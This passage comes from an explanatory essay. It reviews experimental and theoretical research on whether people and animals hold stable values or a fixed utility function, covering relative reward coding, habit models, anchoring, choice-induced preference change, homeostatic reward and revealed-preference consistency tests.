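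People can also reduce the distortion when they have a reason to. In *Human value learning and representation reflect rational adaptation to task demands*, Juechems, Altun and colleagues (2022) gave two groups the same learning experiences but different expectations. The group that expected to compare items across contexts learned values that were closer to absolute than the group that expected only the original contexts. In *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) describe an experiment by Hayes and Wedell in which attention had a similar effect. Context influenced later choices less when the experimenters occasionally asked people how much reward they expected from an option than when they asked how people felt about it. Relative coding may therefore be a sensible way to save effort for someone who has no reason to think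 she will need the amounts.

### A reward for picking the best

Molinaro and Collins doubt that the brain rescales rewards in these tasks. They propose that people get an extra, internal reward for reaching a goal, which here is picking the best available option. In their model, the value of an outcome is w × (1 if it was the best available, otherwise 0) + (1 − w) × the actual reward.

Suppose w is 0.5 and 100 points count as 1. A 50-point symbol that was the best in its context is then worth 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. If it was the middle one, it is worth only 0.25. That is much closer to the value of a 14-point symbol (0.07) than to that of a best symbol worth 86 points (0.93). The model therefore explains, without an added power, two of the results that the plain range rule missed: the low value of middle symbols and the preference for 86 over 50 among the best ones.

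Molinaro and Collins designed an experiment to separate the two accounts. Fifty people learned two sets of three symbols, with the symbols in each set worth 14, 50 and 86 points. On some trials, they could choose between only two symbols from a set. The 50-point symbol in the first set often appeared with just the 14-point one, so it was often the best choice, while the 50-point symbol in the second set often appeared with just the 86-point one. Because both sets had the same range, the range rule gives the two 50-point symbols equal value.

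In direct comparisons, people chose the 50-point symbol from the first set 76% of the time. They also rated it at 56 points on average, and the other symbol at 39. Molinaro and Collins had predicted these results and found the same pattern in a second sample of 55 people. The range rule could still explain the preference if people treated each combination of available symbols as a separate context. To discourage this, Molinaro and Collins ran a version in which the unavailable symbol stayed on the screen with its payoff, and the preference remained.

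On older data the two accounts are closer. The goal model best described 34% of people in a set of 800, and the range model best described 19%. Among the 60 people from 2018, the range model was slightly ahead (52% against 45%). The later paper *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2025) supports the assumption that reaching a goal can itself be rewarding. People learned which keys to press when the only feedback was an abstract picture that the experimenters had labelled "goal" or "nongoal", though they learned less well than from points.

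If this account is right, a point is always worth the same to people, but they also value doing as well as they can. A stable set of values could include both success and money. The problem arises in the transfer test, where people still value a symbol partly for the success it brought in an earlier choice among different options, even though choosing it no longer brings that success.

### Habit

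In Molinaro and Collins's experiment, the favoured 50-point symbol was also the one people had chosen more often during learning. Wagner and colleagues think this alone may explain the preference. In their model, people learn the actual payoffs, but each symbol also has a habit score between 0 and 1. Each time a person chooses a symbol, its score moves a small fraction of the way towards 1, and each time she passes it over, it moves the same fraction of the way towards 0. Her choices depend on the sum of the learned payoff and the habit score. If the fraction is 2% and she chooses a symbol every time, its score rises from 0 to about 0.45 after 30 trials and 0.64 after 50.

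Wagner and colleagues tested this in nine new tasks with 351 people and reanalysed six earlier datasets with 350 more. In the most informative task, people saw a pair of symbols with similar odds (70% and 50%) 50 times and a pair with less similar odds (70% and 40%) 30 times. Relative value and the goal account both imply that people should still prefer the 70% symbol that was paired with the 40% one. Instead, 71% of the 49 people preferred the 70% symbol from the pair they had seen more often.

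This is strong evidence that relative value isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that habit is the cause. The extra trials also gave people more information about that symbol, and Wagner and colleagues found that the more often people had chosen a symbol, the less their ratings of its payoff varied. A preference for the better-known symbol could produce the same result.

Two other tasks used the same two pairs of symbols. In one pair, the symbols gave a reward 60% and 40% of the time overall, and in the other, 76% and 56%. In one task, the early trials made the 76% symbol look worse than its partner, and only half of 30 people later preferred it to the 60% symbol. In the other task, which had no such misleading trials, 83% of 29 people did. The misleading trials had also led people to choose the 76% symbol less often during learning.

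Across the 15 datasets, the habit model usually fitted best. It beat the range rule with the added power on the two datasets from the 2023 experiments that Wagner and colleagues reanalysed. A relative-value model fitted better in the task without the misleading start, although it predicted indifference where people had a clear preference. The goal model fitted better when people learned one set of symbols worth 70, 60 and 50 points and another worth 70, 40 and 10. There, 74% of people preferred the 70-point symbol from the wider set, which the range rule doesn't explain either, because it gives both symbols a score of 1.

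There are two reasons for caution about the habit model's overall lead. First, Wagner and colleagues fitted the models to the learning phase as well as the transfer test, so some of the lead may come from predicting that people repeat their choices while learning, which nobody disputes. Second, on the data in which Bavard and colleagues made the best symbol unavailable, the habit model fitted better when those forced choices did not add to the habit score. If simply making a choice builds a preference for it, forced choices should have added to the score too.

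On the habit account, value is not relative. People know what the symbols pay, but a tendency to repeat past choices biases what they choose, so an observer who inferred their values directly from their choices would be mistaken. The ratings don't fit this account neatly. In the model, habit affects only choices, but people rated symbols they had chosen more often as paying more, even when the true payoffs were equal. Either habit also changes beliefs about payoffs, or people had chosen those symbols more often because they already overestimated their payoffs.

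### A third, inferior option

An experiment without choices during learning can help separate these explanations. In *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos (2025) showed 98 people three coloured coins, one at a time. People clicked on each coin three times and saw a cloud of dots representing its value. They estimated each coin's value before they began choosing between the coins. The best coin was worth 50 or 55, the second was worth 5 less, and the third was worth either 18 or 40.

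When the third coin was worth 40 instead of 18, people gave lower estimates for both of the better coins. Habit can't explain this, because everyone had clicked on every coin equally often. The goal account doesn't easily explain it either, because there had been no right choice to make. Comparison with the other coins must have affected the estimates, but only slightly, since they still followed the true values very closely.

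The result also reopens the question of which of the two formulas is right. Suppose two coins are worth 50 and 45, and the value of a third rises from 18 to 40. The divisive score of the best coin then falls from 50/113 = 0.44 to 50/135 = 0.37, and people's estimates also fell. The range formula given earlier lowers the second coin's score from 0.84 to 0.5 but leaves the best coin's score at 1. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos test a different version of the range rule, which only divides by the width of the range and implies that estimates of the top two coins should both rise.

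The divisive rule also implies that a better third coin should make people worse at telling the top two apart, but many participants got better at it. The researchers suggest instead that people compare the coins in memory, two at a time, and value each by how often it wins. Because memory is imprecise, a coin worth 40 beats one worth 45 fairly often, while a coin worth 18 rarely does.

In the choices that followed, people's preference between the two better coins was the same whether or not the third was on the screen. The preference depended instead on which coins they had learned about together.

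### From points to what people care about

No single explanation covers all these results. Habit best explains the effect of showing one pair more often, the goal account explains the results for the middle symbols well, and the coin results show that comparison can distort estimates even when people make no choices. Several of these processes probably operate together, in proportions that depend on the task.

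The choices in these experiments were very different from the ones people care about most. The stakes were tiny. Anlló and colleagues scaled payments to the price of a student lunch, and participants in their 11-country study earned an average bonus of €5.40. The largest single outcome in the 2018 experiments was €1. The symbols meant nothing to people beforehand and differed only in how much they paid and how often. Someone choosing between two careers can ask what each involves, take months to decide, and expect to compare options from very different parts of life. The written gambles and the results of Juechems and colleagues suggest that all of this should make her valuations less relative.

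Other things that matter to people, such as jobs, towns and friends, are more like the symbols, because people may know them mainly from experience and judge each against a few local alternatives. Someone could easily overrate a bad job because the alternatives she knew were worse. But if learning what another job was really like would change her mind, she was mistaken about the job, and her values may have been stable throughout.

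The transfer tests are therefore better evidence that people misjudge what their options deliver than that they lack a fixed utility function. The gambling studies by Brochard and colleagues in the previous section are more relevant to whether people have a fixed utility function, although their evidence is less consistent. Participants could see exactly how much they might win or lose, yet they weighed losses differently depending on the gains they had recently been offered.

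## How does past experience change what is valued?

The gambling results of Brochard and colleagues may count against a fixed utility function, depending on how the earlier gambles had their effect. A good dinner, for example, makes food worth less to a person, but only because she is no longer hungry, and a fixed utility function can take hunger into account.

### Present state and past path

A fixed utility function can account for values that depend on a person's present state, such as hunger or wealth. It can assign different utilities to "soup while hungry" and "soup while full", say 8 and 2, and those numbers can stay the same all the person's life while their hunger comes and goes. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli wrote that a gain of a thousand ducats means more to a pauper than to a rich man. One fixed function of total wealth can describe both of them.

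A person's values are path dependent if they depend on the order or circumstances of her past experiences, even when the world and her body end up in the same state. Suppose she judges each reward against a reference point, m, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards every reward she receives. If she gets 10 and then 2, m rises to 5 and then falls to 3.5. If she gets 2 and then 10, m rises to 1 and then to 5.5. Her total is 12 in both cases, but a further reward of 4 is a gain of 0.5 in the first and a loss of 1.5 in the second. The value of that reward therefore cannot be calculated from her total alone.

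The faster m moves, the faster the effect of the past fades. If she now receives the 4, m becomes 3.75 or 4.75, depending on her history. The gap between the two has shrunk from 2 to 1, and it halves again with each later reward. If m moved only 1% of the way each time, over a third of the gap would remain after 100 rewards.

### Reward as progress towards a desired state

An influential theory of where reward comes from starts with homeostasis, the process by which the body keeps its temperature, water and energy close to desired levels, or setpoints. In reinforcement learning, a programmer can write a machine's reward function by hand, but an animal has to work out for itself how rewarding an apple is. Juechems and Summerfield propose in *Where does value come from?* (2019) that it does so by checking how much closer the apple brings it to its setpoints.

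Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, had already worked out the mathematics for bodily needs. The animal's "drive" is the distance between its internal state and its setpoints, and the reward from an outcome is the resulting fall in drive:

reward = distance before − distance after

Suppose an animal's setpoint for water is 10. If its level is 4, a drink of 3 units cuts the distance to the setpoint from 6 to 3, for a reward of 3. If its level is 9, the same drink takes it to 12, and the distance grows from 1 to 2, for a reward of −1.

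When an animal has several needs, the model combines them into a single distance from its setpoints. By the Pythagorean theorem, an animal that is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water is 5 units away. Two units of food would bring it about 0.9 units closer, but one unit of each would bring it about 1.4 units closer. The model therefore explains why animals often prefer a mixture, and why each extra unit of the same thing is worth less.

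With fixed setpoints, the value of the next drink depends only on how much water the animal has now, not on how it got there. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the total reward also depends only on where the animal starts and ends. If its distance from the setpoint goes from 6 to 3, up to 5 and down to 1, the rewards are 3, −2 and 4, which add up to 5, the same as for going straight from 6 to 1. Keramati and Gutkin point out that an animal that added up rewards this way would be indifferent between a safe route and one that nearly killed it. They prove that an animal that discounts later rewards will keep its deviations small, because reaching the setpoint sooner increases its total discounted reward. Discounting makes the timing of rewards matter, but the value of each drink still depends only on the animal's state when it drinks. All these rewards are changes in one fixed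 function, the negative of the distance from the setpoints.

Path dependence arises if the setpoints themselves change. Juechems and Summerfield extend the model to goals such as financial security, professional status and moral worth, and think that people learn many of these setpoints. They also suggest that a setpoint could be a running average of past options, much like m in the example above. As possible evidence of a setpoint for money, they cite a study of taxi drivers who tended to stop work once they had earned a certain sum, even on days with plenty of customers.

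The extended theory is much less secure than the account of thirst. In one supporting experiment, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and their choices depended both on what was on offer and on which animal they were short of. But the experimenters paid them according to whichever animal they had fewer of, so they earned more by keeping the two in balance. Juechems and Summerfield also admit they don't know how people acquire goals such as becoming a lawyer, and think the process is probably partly arbitrary. Without an account of that process, we can't use the model to work out how much a person's values depend on her past.

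### Food first met when hungry

Animals can value a food source more if they discovered it while hungry, even when another source offers the same food. If setpoints were fixed, hunger at the time of discovery should make no difference. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* (Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro, 2022) reviews a series of experiments showing that it does. In one, starlings learned to peck at one symbol for food when they were hungry and at another when they had already eaten. They met the symbols one at a time, so they could not form a habit of choosing one over the other. When the experimenters later offered both, the birds preferred the symbol they had learned about while hungry, whether or not they were hungry when choosing. In some versions, the food from that symbol took up to 17.5 seconds to arrive, compared with 10 seconds for the other. The birds took account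 of the extra wait, but their preference could still lead them to choose the slower source.

*Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that grasshoppers prefer foods they ate when short of energy to foods they ate when full, however hungry they are during the test. Kacelnik and colleagues report similar results in fish and pigeons.

Effort can have the same effect as hunger. *Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules* describes an experiment in which starlings had to make sixteen one-metre flights for food from one source and four for identical food from another. When they could later have either without flying, they preferred the one that had required sixteen flights, so they were not choosing it for the work itself. Birds that had waited longer for one source, by contrast, were later indifferent between the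 two.

These cases clearly show path dependence in choice. The bird's present hunger and the food on offer are the same for both symbols, and only the circumstances of learning differ. It is less clear that these cases show path-dependent *values*. Kacelnik and colleagues think the bird remembers how much good the food did it when it learned each symbol, and later compares these memories. A meal does more good to a hungry bird, so the bird gives a higher value to the symbol it learned while hungry.

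Van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia*, offer an explanation that relies more on belief. In their model, an animal estimates how much food each option gives, and it learns faster when hungry. With the hunger levels in their simulations and a learning rate of 0.1, each meal closes 40% of the gap between the estimate and the true amount when the animal is hungry, but only 0.4% when it is nearly full. If two options both give an amount of 1 and both estimates start at 0, then after five meals of each, the estimate is about 0.92 for the option eaten when hungry and 0.02 for the other, so the animal prefers the first. Hunger at the time of choice multiplies both estimates by the same number, which makes the animal keener to eat but doesn't change which option it prefers. With enough meals, both estimates would reach 1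 and the preference would disappear. On this account, the animal has learned less about one of the options, and its underlying values haven't changed.

A different starling experiment suggests that mistaken beliefs aren't the whole explanation. The birds learned about two options in one setting, with delays of 5 and 10 seconds before food arrived, and two in another, with delays of 10 and 20 seconds. They later preferred the 10-second option that had been the better of its pair to the one that had been the worse. When the experimenters lengthened the preferred option's delay to 14 seconds, the birds were indifferent between the two. In the similar transfer tests with people, participants misjudged how much the symbols paid, but Kacelnik and colleagues report that the starlings' memory for the delays did not depend on the setting. The birds seem to have known how long each option took and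 still liked one more than its delay justified.

### Monkeys and rewards that changed every few weeks

Most laboratory studies of adaptation last an hour or so. Bujold, Ferrari-Toniolo and Schultz (2021), in *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys*, kept the same range of rewards for weeks before changing it, and measured utility directly with gambles. Three macaques chose between a guaranteed amount of blackcurrant juice and a gamble with an even chance of either of two other amounts. Lines on a screen showed the amounts and odds, and the monkeys had learned to read these lines over more than 10,000 training trials.

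The method resembles the one for the traveller and her three cities, with the lowest and highest amounts in the range as the ends of the scale. Each amount that a monkey finds as good as a gamble becomes a point on its utility curve and then a prize in the next gambles. The curves were mostly S-shaped, which means the monkeys tended to gamble when the amounts were small and play safe when they were large.

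Changing the range of amounts on offer then tests whether the curve is fixed. Suppose that, when the range is 0 to 1 ml, a monkey switches from gambling to playing safe at 0.5 ml. If its curve is fixed, it should always gamble when the range shrinks to 0–0.5 ml. If the curve shrinks along with the range, the switch should move to 0.25 ml, and the monkey should now prefer a certain 0.4 ml to an even chance of 0.3 or 0.5 ml. Rescaling the utilities alone could not produce this reversal, because it leaves preferences unchanged.

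Bujold and colleagues summarised the outcome with a coefficient that is 0 if the curve for a narrow range is a piece of the curve for the full range, and 1 if it is the whole curve squeezed into the narrow range.

| Monkey | Ranges in order | Low range | High range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low (22 days), full (31 days), high (17 days) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| B | Low (33 days), high (19 days), full (18 days) | 1.14 | 0.69 |
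| C | Full (14 days), low (54 weeks, then 43 days of tests) | 0.98 | – |

The low range was 0–0.5 ml and the high range was 0.5–1 ml. The full range was 0–1 ml for Monkeys A and B and 0.1–1.3 ml for Monkey C.

The curves moved, but often not all the way, and the point at which Monkeys A and B switched from gambling to playing safe remained biased toward the rewards they had known before. When Bujold and colleagues simulated a monkey with a fixed curve, the coefficients were 0.01 and 0.10, so the method alone did not produce the larger shifts, though Monkey A's 0.21 in the high range is not much above those values. Monkey C had spent over a year with small rewards before the second set of tests, and its curve had adapted almost completely, as we'd expect if the influence of old experience fades slowly.

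The most direct sign of path dependence is that Monkey B, which came to the high range from the low range, adapted to it much more than Monkey A, which came from the full range. But neither monkey came to the same range from two different ranges, so the two could just differ in temperament. Thirst might also play a part. Rewards in the high range were on average about three times as large as in the low range, and a monkey that has drunk more may treat gambles differently because it is less thirsty. Even so, the study is better evidence against a fixed function than the transfer tests are, because the monkeys could see what each option offered and still changed how they ranked gambles.

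### Fast and slow adaptation

Bujold and colleagues suggest that value depends on both slow learning about what rewards to expect and a rapid comparison of each reward with the others available now. Their method needed whole sessions to trace a curve, so it could not detect the rapid comparison.

Zimmermann, Glimcher and Louie (2018), in *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior*, studied changes within a session by having two monkeys choose between amounts of two juices. Some trials repeated the same offers in every block. The other trials offered amounts that varied a little in some blocks and a lot in others, around the same average. Both monkeys chose more consistently on the repeated offers in the blocks with little variation, as efficient coding predicts. The rate at which they would exchange one juice for the other did not change.

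To explain this, Zimmermann and colleagues built a model with two linked circuits, both based on divisive normalisation. A fast circuit compares the options on the current trial. A slow circuit tracks rewards over many trials and weakens the fast circuit's response when those rewards have been large. In one simulation, the slow circuit took a thousand times as long to respond as the fast one. The monkeys' choices are compatible with a fixed utility function, because only the reliability of those choices changed. In the formula that value learning uses for imperfect choosers, this would be a change in β, not in the utilities. Adaptation over minutes may therefore do little more than make choices more or less reliable, while the slower adaptation that Bujold and colleagues measured seems to change preferences between gambles.

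### Arbitrary first prices

A single irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, an effect that looks like path dependence. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for the last two digits of their social security number in dollars, then stated the most they would pay. Their answers could commit them to a real purchase. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

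Yet the students were consistent in other ways. Over 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the higher-rated wine above the lower-rated one. Ariely and colleagues think that a person starts with only a range of acceptable prices, and that her first decision within that range becomes "imprinted" and constrains later ones. If she has agreed to pay $25 for an ordinary wine, she will value a better one at more than $25. An observer who saw only her later choices might conclude from their consistency that she had a stable utility function, but with different digits, she would have been just as consistent at other prices.

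The students may have been guessing what the products sold for, so Ariely and colleagues also used an unpleasant high-pitched noise, which has no market price. They played it to 132 people for 30 seconds, then asked some whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of various lengths. The average was 40 cents for those first asked about 10 cents and 60 cents for those first asked about 50. The participants had just heard the noise, so they can hardly have been mistaken about what it was like.

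Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna and found a weaker effect (*One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, 2014). The averages were 20 and 25 cents, a rise of 29% compared with about 50% in the original, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.25). As in the original, they treated any answer above 100 cents as 101. Without that adjustment, the averages were practically identical.

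*Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2013), a post on the blog Data Colada, objects to calling the replication a failure and argues that the new results are entirely consistent with the original ones. The objection has some force, because the replication was too small to rule out a fairly large effect. Maniadis and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from their experiment alone, and note that the original data from the noise study are lost, which makes an exact comparison impossible. It is reasonable to believe that anchors affect prices, but not to rely on the threefold differences in the keyboard study. The order of the products hardly changed, so the anchor mainly changed the rate at which people would trade goods for money.

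### Does choosing something make people like it more?

Ariely and colleagues' account implies that a person's own choices can shape what she later values. Psychologists have studied this since 1956, when Jack Brehm introduced the "free-choice" experiment. A participant rates a set of items, chooses between two that she rated about equally, then rates them all again. She typically rates the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation is that remembering the good points of something she turned down causes discomfort, called cognitive dissonance, so she comes to like it less.

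*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences change, because ratings are imprecise. Suppose that Jane really likes one print at 7 and another at 5, and John likes them the other way round, but both carelessly rate each print 6 at first. Each then chooses the print they really prefer. If they rate more carefully the second time, the chosen print goes from 6 to 7 and the rejected one from 6 to 5. The choice revealed which print each person already preferred and did not change how much they liked either one.

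Chen and Risen tested this by having people rate the items twice *before* choosing. The ratings still moved towards the item people later chose, even though the choice could not have caused the change. Chen and Risen also offered a proof that the traditional experiment must produce the effect under broad conditions. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found that the theorem is false as stated, though part of it can be saved. The practical objection doesn't depend on the theorem, because the experiment showed the problem directly.

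Better designs can separate the two explanations. One compares people who rate, choose and rate again with people who rate twice and then choose. Any shift in the second group comes from imprecise ratings, so only the extra shift in the first group can be due to choosing. In another, people believe they made a choice that was really random and so can't reveal an existing preference, for example because they were told they chose subliminally.

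Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that avoided the problem, with a total of 2,191 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no sign that it was due to journals favouring positive results. This is strong evidence that choosing can change how people rate things.

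Having chosen or rejected something before may not change what people choose when money is at stake. In Alós-Ferrer and Granic's *Does choice change preferences?* (2021), people first chose between a lottery and another that was obviously better or obviously worse. For example, one lottery gave a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50, and the alternative might offer the same odds with a top prize 20 pence higher or lower. This let the experimenters decide at random whether someone would choose or reject the lottery, without deceiving anyone. The participants then chose between the same lottery and a new one that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Among the 586 people whose first choices were all sensible, those who had chosen the original lotteries picked them again 6.05 times out of 8 on average, compared with 6.02 times for those who had rejected them.

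The two results are compatible. Taking the obviously better lottery involves no sacrifice, so a person has nothing to justify to herself afterwards, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic say that they did not test choices with real trade-offs. The lotteries also had exact odds and prizes, whereas the rating studies often use things like holiday destinations that people know only by name. Choosing probably changes a person's preferences more when they were vague to begin with.

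Researchers also disagree about how long the change lasts. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes an early study of job choices in which the change had disappeared after 90 minutes. But in an experiment reported in PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*, people still rated the holiday destinations they had chosen more highly three years later, though not when a computer had told them what to choose. Deciding for themselves may have made them think harder about what each place had to offer, so some of the lasting change could be in what they believed about the places.

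## Could stable values lie beneath the shifting code?

Neurons may rescale value while later circuits correct for the rescaling, much as someone who knows a camera's exposure setting can work out how bright the scene was. The person's values would then stay the same while the neural signals changed. If so, we could learn from relative coding how the brain carries information about value, but little about whether a person has a utility function.

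### From the senses to the absence of wants

The AI safety writer Luke Muehlhauser took a gloomier view in 2011, drawing on a book by the neuroscientist Paul Glimcher. He pointed out that the eye discards the absolute intensity of light, so blue jeans look the same indoors and in bright sun. Hearing, touch and taste work in a similar way, and neurons that encode value also seem to do so relative to a reference point. If wanting something consists in having neurons that encode its value, he argued, it is unclear how anyone can want an objective state of affairs, which is what a utility function is supposed to assign numbers to.

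Muehlhauser imagined someone with a disorder that a 140-volt shock would cure. A brain that could value only sensations could not value that shock, because no sensory signal carries the information "140 volts".

His readers replied that people care about many things they never sense directly, such as a bank balance, or a wife's love, which a husband must infer from subtle evidence. The patient may not feel everything her sensory code throws away, but she can read the voltage off a dial, and she can value anything she can find out about or even just think about. Another reader pointed out that throwing information away helps vision. The colour of the jeans is an objective property, and the eye keeps track of it by discounting the sunlight.

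Muehlhauser partly conceded, limiting his claim to the mechanism he had described and calling the finding a constraint on theories of motivation. I think the readers were right about what people *can* value, but their reply doesn't show that people value those things consistently. Someone can care about her bank balance and still value $100 differently after a month of handling large sums.

### Monkeys that kept their exchange rate

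The best evidence that the brain corrects for its own rescaling comes from monkeys choosing between juices. Suppose juice A comes in amounts up to 2 drops and juice B in amounts up to 5, and the cells for each juice use their full firing range. One drop of A then produces half the maximum firing rate, and so do 2.5 drops of B. A circuit that only compared firing rates would treat one drop of A as worth 2.5 drops of B. If the experimenter now offers up to 10 drops of B, the cells adapt, and it takes 5 drops to reach half the maximum. With that circuit, the monkey would start demanding 5 drops of B for one of A, and an experimenter could produce any exchange rate by choosing the ranges.

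Rustichini and colleagues tested this prediction in 220 sessions with two monkeys. Partway through each session, they halved or doubled the range of one juice and measured the exchange rate before and after. Without any correction, one rate should have been about twice the other. The average ratio between the two rates was 1.006, statistically indistinguishable from 1, and the result held for each animal. The design also controlled for a monkey getting tired of one juice.

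Rustichini and colleagues propose that the correction happens in the connections between these cells and the next stage of the circuit. Suppose the cells for juice B can fire at up to 50 spikes a second. With a range of 5 drops, 2.5 drops produce 25 spikes a second, but with a range of 10 drops, they produce 12.5. If the connections become twice as strong when the range doubles, 12.5 spikes have the same effect that 25 had before, and the exchange rate stays the same. They made this prediction in 2017 and left it for later experiments to test.

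The brain gains precision by rescaling a signal, and it keeps that gain when it undoes the rescaling, because strengthening the connections amplifies the signal and the noise together. As this account predicts, the monkeys chose more reliably in sessions with narrower ranges. They lost about 5% of the available value, on a scale where perfect choice loses nothing and random choice loses 100%. In a simulation where their choices were only a tenth as sensitive to value, the loss was 55%.

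So shifting neurons are compatible with stable preferences, and may help an animal act on them. But the experiment covers only one exchange rate in a single session. A utility function also has to account for choices between gambles, and when Bujold and colleagues changed the range of rewards for weeks at a time, their monkeys' choices between gambles changed too. Stronger or weaker connections couldn't have prevented this, because they only change the scale of the values, which doesn't affect which of two gambles is better.

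### Why people's transfer tests look different

Monkeys correct for context well, yet people in transfer tests sometimes prefer symbols that gave them smaller rewards. The two tasks differ in the information they provide. To correct for a change of scale, a neural circuit needs information about the current range of rewards. The monkeys had it, because they could see how many drops of each juice were on offer and the same two juices were paired throughout. A person in a transfer test compares two symbols from memory. She may remember that a symbol was the better one in its pair but not how large the pair's rewards were, and without that she can't correct for the difference in scale.

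This explanation fits what happens when people get the missing information. In Anlló and colleagues' study, people chose the better option much more often when they could read the amounts and odds. When Klein and colleagues gave feedback during the transfer phase, people learned to pick the better symbol within a few trials. When two symbols were equally good, a slight preference for the one that had once had the worse partner lasted into the second half of the phase. It was significant in one experiment (p = 0.025) and not quite in the other (p = 0.065). This preference didn't reduce people's expected rewards, so they had little reason to unlearn it.

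Rustichini and colleagues also suggest that if the connections adjust more slowly than the neurons, choices should be biased for a while after each change of context. They note that framing and anchoring effects look like small biases of this kind. I doubt that this explains the classic cases, because Tversky and Kahneman's participants chose between life-saving programmes described in words, with no series of earlier offers for their neurons to adapt to.

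### Do people's purchases fit one function?

Economists can look for a stable scale of value in a person's choices, without examining her brain. Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and a shopper spends $10 on 2 apples and 4 loaves. She could have bought 4 apples and 2 loaves for $8, so she evidently prefers the basket she bought. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends $10 on 4 apples and 2 loaves, although her old basket would now cost only $8. This purchase shows the opposite preference. As long as she would rather have more food than less, no single utility function can produce both choices.

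The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, rules out contradictions like this one, including longer loops that run through many purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat and his successors proved that a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function (one in which, among other things, more is better) would produce them all. Since almost everyone contradicts themselves occasionally, researchers usually report a score between 0 and 1, showing how far they would have to shrink the person's budgets to remove every contradiction. Our shopper scores 0.8, because each basket she turned down cost 80% of what she spent.

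Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran the best-known large test of consistency, using a panel of Dutch households. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided tokens between two accounts at an exchange rate that changed from round to round. Only one of the accounts, picked at random, would pay out. The average consistency score of the 1,182 participants was 0.881, according to slides by one of the researchers, Silverman (2015), and the median was 0.930. A tenth of them scored below 0.68. In a 2010 draft, Choi and colleagues reported that 45% scored above 0.95, a common threshold for treating someone as consistent. A score one standard deviation higher went with 15–19% more household wealth, even among people with similar incomes.

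A person can be consistent in one part of life and less so in another, which weakens the support these scores seem to give to a single utility function. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the consistency of 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, first in a token experiment much like the Dutch one and then in their purchases of meat and vegetables over 24 months. The average scores were almost the same, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. Yet a customer's score in the experiment was practically no help in predicting her score in the supermarket.

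The supermarket score is also less impressive than it looks. Real customers were clearly more consistent than simulated shoppers who spent their money completely at random, only 6% of whom scored above 0.9. But Chen and colleagues then tried a tougher comparison, in which they kept each person's own ways of dividing her money but shuffled them between months or rounds. In the experiment, 77% of people were significantly more consistent than their own shuffled choices, compared with only 23% in the supermarket. The other shoppers weren't necessarily buying food at random, because someone who divides her money in much the same way every month will look about as consistent after shuffling as before. But her high score is weak evidence that she responds to prices as a utility function would require.

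The test gets weaker as the number of goods grows. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, calculated how often random spending would satisfy GARP. With 10 shopping trips and 9 goods, it passes over 90% of the time, and with 24 goods, over 99.9%. Shoppers contradict themselves only if their spending leans towards goods that are expensive now and were cheap on another trip. Our shopper did this with two goods, but when random spending is spread over dozens, it leans towards some of these goods and away from others, which mostly cancels out. Crawford and Tian show that the test becomes much harder to pass if researchers assume that the goods fall into groups. If 24 goods form six groups of four and the total utility is a sum over the groups, random spending passes about 0.5% of the time. However, a shopper may then fail because the assumed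 grouping is wrong.

*Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) gives the standard interpretation of passing a demanding version of the test, which is that the person chooses *as if* she were maximising a stable utility function, without doing so consciously. She might be following a rule of thumb. For example, a shopper who always spends half her food money on meat and half on vegetables will pass perfectly, because her purchases maximise the amount of meat multiplied by the amount of vegetables, even if she has never considered how much she likes either. The test also doesn't show whether the function that fits her token choices is related to the one that fits her shopping. In Ariely and colleagues' study, students' prices followed the digits of their social security numbers but still put the products in a sensible order. Good scores are evidence that many people are fairly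 consistent within one kind of decision, but not that a single function fits all their decisions.

### A planner hidden behind habit and reflex

Muehlhauser later suggested that people might have a utility function after all, hidden by the other processes that shape their choices. He relied on work by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, who distinguishes at least three systems that influence choice. The first plans by working out what each action would lead to and how good that would be. The second, habit, stores how well each action has turned out in the past. The third is reflex, such as moving towards food and away from pain.

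The systems can produce conflicting responses. Suppose an animal has learned to press a lever for cheese, and someone then poisons the cheese. The planning system can predict that pressing the lever will now lead to harm. The habit system stores only that pressing was rewarded in the past, so it keeps the animal pressing. Reflexes can also persist when they don't work. If an experimenter makes food retreat when an animal approaches and come closer when it backs away, the animal keeps approaching.

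Perhaps the planning system has consistent values, and people violate the axioms because habit and reflex interfere. Muehlhauser thought he might disown habit and reflex on reflection, though he also said nobody knew whether the planning system used anything like a coherent utility function. The habit model that Wagner and colleagues fitted to transfer tests is a small version of the same idea. It adds a habit score to a correctly learned payoff, so subtracting that score leaves ordinary stable values.

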